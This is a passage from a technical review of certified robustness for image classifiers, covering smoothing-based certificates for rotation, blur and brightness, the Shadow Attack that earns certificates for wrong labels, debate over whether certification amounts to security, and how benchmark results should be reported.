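Their method collects the outputs for many noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. Suppose a ball of radius R around this centre would still contain more than half of the outputs after any change to the input of L2 size up to ε. The smallest ball for the changed input then has a radius of at most R. The two balls overlap because one contains at least half of the changed input's outputs and the other contains more than half, so by the triangle inequality their centres are at most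 2R apart.

In practice the bound is larger than 2R. Finding the smallest ball exactly is too hard, and the approximation that Kumar and Goldstein use raises the bound to 3R. LPIPS in its usual squared form satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which raises the bound to 10R.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the LPIPS version on BigGAN, a network that turns a code of 128 numbers into a 128 × 128 picture. They certified that small changes to the code, with L2 limits from 0.01 to 0.05, cause limited changes to the picture. This is useful for a network that generates or restores images, but it doesn't show that a classifier gives the same label to every photograph that looks like the original. To show that, a certificate would have to use the perceptual distance to limit the attacker's changes to the input, which they leave to future work.

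*Double Down on Defense* (2026) makes the same distinction for perceptual hashes, short fingerprints used to recognise copies of known images. It certifies that an attacker cannot turn a match into a non-match by changing the image within a certain radius, but it measures that radius as an L2 distance between pixels.

### Certifying rotation, blur and brightness

A certificate can cover rotation directly. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies against changes that depend on one or a few numbers, such as the angle of a rotation or the strength of a blur. The attacker can choose any values within a stated range, and the certificate shows that none of them changes the label.

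For some transformations, the method adds noise to the numbers that describe the transformation instead of to the pixels. Shifting a photograph by 5 pixels and then by 3 is the same as shifting it by 8, so an attacker's shift only moves the centre of the random shifts that the classifier votes on. The usual smoothing argument therefore applies to the shift. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 30 pixels in each direction and 99% of the votes go to one label, that label is certified for every shift of up to 30 × 2.326, or about 70 pixels. This limit doesn't depend on the number of pixels in the photograph, so there is no √d penalty.

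Blur adds up in the same way if its strength is measured as the squared width of the blurring filter. Since an attacker can only add blur, Li and colleagues can use noise that is never negative. Their theorem implies that, when 99% of the votes go to one class, exponential noise certifies an increase in blur strength of 3.9 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

Rotation is harder. Rotated pixels land between the points of the grid, so the computer blends neighbouring values, and two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different picture from one of 30. Li and colleagues therefore return to noise on the pixels and proceed in three steps:

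1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and calculate an ordinary L2 radius for each.
2. Find an upper limit on the L2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the image at the nearest tested angle.
3. Certify the whole range if this limit is smaller than every radius.

The second step uses a finer grid of angles and a Lipschitz constant that bounds how fast the picture changes as it turns. Together they close the kind of gap that remained in the ABS certificate. A fine grid is practical here because it covers only one angle, while a grid for ABS would have to cover a code of eight numbers.

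The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly without an attack. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
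| Blur | squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Resizing | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

These ranges allow changes far larger than any L2 certificate covers. Adding 40% of the full pixel range to every value in such a photograph changes it by an L2 distance of 155, while smoothing on the pixels certifies few photographs beyond a radius of 3. What a range means is also easy to check, since anyone can see that a photograph turned by 30 degrees shows the same object, but nobody can look through all the images within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

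For brightness and blur, the certified accuracy is within about a point of the accuracy under attack, so a better proof could hardly improve it. For rotation and resizing, the main limit is the smoothed classifier. Smoothing provides a proof in those cases but no measured gain in robustness, since the ordinary network did as well as the smoothed one under rotation attacks and 13 points better under resizing attacks.

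Photographs are still much harder to certify than digits when the threat model is a transformation that people consider harmless instead of a pixel distance. The only resizing range that Li and colleagues used on all three datasets was up to 30%, and certified accuracy for that range was 97.2% on MNIST, 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 26.4% on ImageNet.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact transformation in the proof. For shifts, the computer fills the empty edge with a mirror image of the picture, and for rotations it blackens everything outside a central circle, but a real camera does neither. Certificates for combined changes are possible but cover fewer photographs. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 32.8% for blur, shift, brightness and contrast together, over smaller ranges. It was 26.6% for a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a brightness change of up to 20% and an arbitrary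 L2 change of up to 0.05. Changes in viewing angle or background have no such simple formula.

Recent work tries to cover changes of that kind by learning them. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to changes in an image's content. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to specify a change in colour, style, texture or background, then certifies how far an image can move in that direction before the model's label changes. In one example, making a samosa rounder eventually changes the label to "gyoza".

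Text prompts can describe many more changes than formulas can, but what the certificate covers again depends on a learned model. If the model represents "rounder" differently from how a person understands it, the proof applies to the model's representation. The method allows for mismatch up to a stated limit, but there is no standard measure of whether a change matches its description, so the paper relies partly on inspecting examples by eye.

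## What can a certificate on a benchmark be taken to show?

An attacker can evade most certificates with a change that exceeds the certified radius but that people hardly notice. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that such an attacker can even obtain a certificate for the wrong label.

### Certificates for wrong labels

The Shadow Attack searches for a change to an image that makes the classifier confident in a wrong label. It penalises changes that are grainy, that shift the picture's average colour, or that alter red, green and blue by different amounts. This favours smooth patterns of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large L2 norm without looking odd.

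An attack on a smoothed classifier has to make a wrong label the most common one among noisy copies of the image. Ghiasi and colleagues added random noise to 400 copies of the altered image and adjusted the alteration over 300 steps to make the base classifier give them the same wrong label. A large majority for that label produces a large certified radius, because the smoothing formula uses only the share of copies given each label.

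The attack made the smoothed classifier mislabel every image on which it did not abstain. A version that changed all three colour channels equally succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the mean certified L2 radii of unaltered and attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
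| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the certified radii for the wrong labels were larger than those for the original images at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues describe this as the general result, but on ImageNet the radii for the wrong labels were about equal to those for the original images at the lowest noise level and nearly 40% smaller at the other two. They tried only ten target labels on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

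They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a form of box training. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the larger networks correctly labelled and certified 28.8% of unaltered pictures on average. After the attack, they mislabelled but still certified 32.7%. At 2/255, the figures were 46.1% and 50.2%, although the attack figure in the paper's text is only about 15%. These counts may include pictures that the networks already mislabelled before the attack.

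None of this contradicts the proofs, as Ghiasi and colleagues point out. A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within the certified radius of the image the classifier receives. Suppose a photograph of a swan has a certified radius of 0.61 as "swan", and an altered version has a certified radius of 0.38 as "hook". Both certificates can be true if the images are at least 0.99 apart, so that the two neighbourhoods don't overlap. Slightly brightening a full-size photograph changes it by much more than that.

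The certificate for "hook" rules out an attack that makes a change smaller than 0.38 to a photograph the classifier labels "swan". The received image could still be a photograph of a swan with a larger change.

### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may harm it. Their central point is that clean and attacked images can both have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with the image.

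A classifier could return the same label for every image, always with 75% of the vote. With a noise level of 0.5, the smoothing formula would give every image a certified radius of 0.34, yet with ten equally common classes, 90% of the labels would be wrong. Researchers can detect these errors by measuring certified accuracy on test images, because they know the correct labels, but a system in use has no correct labels to check against.

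Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information. It produced the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and lowered the median size by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

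An attacker can also choose a change that the certificate does not cover, such as a rotation or a change that is small under a different measure of pixel distance. Borji questions whether attackers need to hide their changes, since nobody looks at every picture in a system that checks millions of faces. He considers backdoors a more practical threat. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the trained classifier responds to a chosen trigger, such as a sticker.

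Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater". They support this with an analogy to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data that companies can use in advertising. They give no case of a certified classifier having this effect, so their concern remains a prediction.

The best reply is in an earlier paper by Mangal, Leino and colleagues, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). They point out that accuracy measured under attack can fall when better attacks are found, as happened with the purifier DiffPure. No future attack within the certified radius can lower certified accuracy.

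Mangal and colleagues state this as a theorem. For any attacker who changes each image by at most ε,

accuracy under attack ≥ certified accuracy at ε

If a classifier labels an image correctly and has a certificate at ε for it, an attacker cannot change that label with a perturbation of size ε or less. The label remains correct as long as the perturbation doesn't change the image's true label.

The theorem assumes that no change within ε alters the true label. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits show that this assumption can fail when the radius is large. The theorem also concerns every image the classifier might receive from some source, while researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample. Mangal and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference. With 95% confidence, the true figure is at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one for a random sample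 of 10,000 images, and at most 12 points below for a sample of 100. The inequality no longer applies if the classifier receives different kinds of images from those in the test set.

A certificate can also be useful while a system is running, because the system can refuse to answer, or ask a person, whenever it cannot certify an image at ε. If it does answer, and the attacker changed the image by no more than ε, the label is the same as for the original image. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and the two papers differ mainly on how much a guarantee is worth when real attackers may exceed ε.

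Mangal and colleagues argue that resistance to tiny pixel changes is a minimum requirement for a secure system, since a classifier without it is plainly unsafe. They also doubt that anyone can define visual similarity precisely enough to prove anything about it. If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks at once.

Their reply justifies using certified accuracy to measure a classifier, but not treating a certificate as a sign that a particular image is genuine. Ghiasi and colleagues' attack defeats that second use. Cullen and colleagues anticipate the objection that partial protection is still worth having, and answer that people will mistake it for full protection. That is a problem with how researchers present certificates, and more precise claims would reduce it.

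### Which images do researchers use?

Cullen and colleagues add that the standard datasets are too uniform to show how well certification would work elsewhere. Many recent papers on verification still use mainly MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) use only these two. *FocusBranch* (2026) adds Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) add traffic signs, and the latter also includes an aircraft-taxiing task.

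Other researchers have moved on to larger photographs. Hu and colleagues certified ImageNet classifiers, and most papers on smoothing do the same. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that label every pixel, and tests them on photographs of pets. Methods that analyse a network's individual neurons depend most on small images, because the computation they need grows quickly with the network's size.

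The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares programs of this kind every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Five of the benchmarks, with 632 problems (19% of the total), include MNIST or CIFAR-10, and three of those five also include other data. Many of the remaining problems do not involve images. The largest benchmark, with 1,080 problems, concerns sentences that people might send to a chatbot, and others concern aircraft collision avoidance and power grids.

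The competition therefore depends less on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than many of the papers do, but it hardly tests full-size photographs. ImageNet appears in one benchmark of 18 problems, and in some of these the attacker can change only a single pixel.

A program's success rate in the competition is also different from certified accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 benchmark, the organisers removed pictures that a simple method could already certify or on which an attack could fool the network. The success rate on the remaining pictures shows how well the program handles hard cases, not what share of ordinary pictures the network handles robustly.

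The competition also shows that a proof's reliability depends on the software that produces it. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and solved 3,164 problems. Another program gave 94, and an unfinished one gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The published counts don't separate false proofs of robustness from faulty claims to have found an attack. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results.

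Researchers can reduce this risk by proving that the certification program is correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) does this for a Lipschitz certificate. On Fashion-MNIST, its result was within 0.05 points of an unverified program's. It too covers only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### A fully stated claim

Ladner and colleagues report results for several box-trained networks, which make it possible to state a claim in full:

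A seven-layer network correctly labels 57.2% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, which are 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For 35.5% of the test pictures, a deterministic proof guarantees that the network still gives the correct label as long as no colour value changes by more than 8 levels out of 255 (L-infinity distance).

Each detail prevents a particular mistake.

| Missing detail | What a reader might wrongly infer | What is true |
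|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8/255 is an L2 radius, which would let an attacker shift every value by only 0.14 levels. | The attacker can shift every value by 8 levels. |
| Radius | The network is much less robust than another in the same study with 66.0% certified accuracy. | The other network's radius is only 2 levels. |
| Resolution | The method can certify full-size photographs at 8 levels. | These pictures have 3,072 values, and a 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many. |
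| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Without an attack, the network is about as accurate as an ordinary one, at roughly 95%. | It mislabels 42.8% of unaltered pictures. |
| Kind of proof | Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, as in smoothing. | The proof involves no random sampling. |
| Data | The network design would do equally well on other photographs. | On Tiny-ImageNet, it has 27.8% certified accuracy at a radius of just 1 level. |

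Units and definitions need the same care. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark lists radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which are evidently grey levels, while other benchmarks write one level as 1/255. *FocusBranch* limits the number of changed pixels and counts a colour pixel once, even if all three of its values change. On CIFAR-10, it therefore could not use one existing attack that counts each value separately.

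The certified figure also depends on the time limit. The program had 1,000 seconds for each picture and ran out of time on 1.3% of them, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. For a wider network at a radius of 2 levels, the program certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the true figure could be as high as 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust than the standard one, even though its certified figure is lower than the standard network's 66.0%.

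An average certified radius can be even less informative than a certified accuracy reported without its details. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier, such as one that gives every image the same label, can have an arbitrarily large average radius. They also found that training methods had raised the average by making classifiers more robust on easy images, while making them less robust on hard ones.

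Retraining the same design may also give a different result. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting point. All were about 99.5% accurate, but at an L-infinity radius of 0.007 their certified robustness on 100 digits averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

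Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certification, none of which exceeded 10 points or came with a confidence interval. The two are not directly comparable, because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, while many of those papers train networks specifically for certification. Results varied far less across De Palma's repeated runs of certified training.

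They also split their 100 test images in half to see whether the networks that did best on one half did best on the other. On MNIST, the correlation between scores on the two halves was at least 0.97. On photographs of the surface of Mars, shrunk to the size of MNIST digits, it was as low as 0.31. With ten networks and 50 images per half, chance may account for some of the difference. Still, a network's certified score on one half of the Mars photographs was a poor guide to its score on the other.
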